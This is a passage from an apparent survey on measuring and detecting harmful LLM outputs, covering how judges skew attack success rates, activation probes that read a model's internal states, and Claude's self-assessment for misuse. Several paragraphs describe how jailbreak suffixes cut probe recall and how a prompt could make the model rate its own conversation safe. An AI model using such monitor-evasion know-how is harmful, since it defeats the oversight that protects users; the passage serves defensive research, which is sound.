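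The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. One defence, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, increased harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points according to the answer-only judge. According to HarmBench, it reduced them by 0.8 points, too small a change to distinguish from no effect, and according to a check for stock refusal phrases, it reduced them by 2.0 points.

Judge errors matter most when a system rarely fails. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and that a judge correctly marks 90% of those as harmful but also marks 1% of the harmless ones. It will mark about 45 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones, which gives a measured attack success rate of 1.45% instead of 0.5%. An evaluator can remove the false positives by reading the 145 marked answers, but finding the five harmful answers that the judge missed would mean searching through more than 9,800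 others.

### Detecting harm from the main model's internal states

Some newer detectors are harder to test apart from the main model because they read its internal states. In a September 2026 proposal, *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi suggest that a language model's internal states already show whether a prompt is harmful. They ran labelled prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the 4,096 values in its final layer at the last token. They then trained a 12.6-million-parameter classifier to predict the label from those values.

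The small classifier's F1 was 99.1% on part of WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. Published results for WildGuard, a guardrail with 7 billion parameters, are 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on Aegis 2.0, so the two were roughly as accurate as each other. The classifier ran in under a millisecond, while the main model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to write its answer.

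These results come from one main model and one layer. Khatri and colleagues trained the classifier separately on examples from each dataset, which may have given it an advantage over guardrails trained on other data. More importantly, they used only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak and left out the adversarial ones, so the 99.1% doesn't show that the classifier resists jailbreaks. They list testing against attacks as future work.

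Khatri and colleagues argue that an attacker without access to a model's internal values cannot easily counter a detector that reads them. But an attacker can change those values without seeing them, by changing the prompt. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a published suffix greatly reduced the recall of MTK, which also reads internal values.

Cunningham and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the general approach. They tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had been trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. The training data included no exchanges from these people. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, which suggests that Khatri and colleagues may have lost useful information by reading only the last layer.

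The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, although the researchers used the test data to choose the weights for each combination.

Anthropic also has the main model judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's answers to have Claude write a safety assessment. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labelled high priority. These figures measure agreement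 with another model, so they leave out any harm that both models missed. The same model also writes both the answer and the assessment, so text that got it to answer a request could also get it to rate the conversation as safe.
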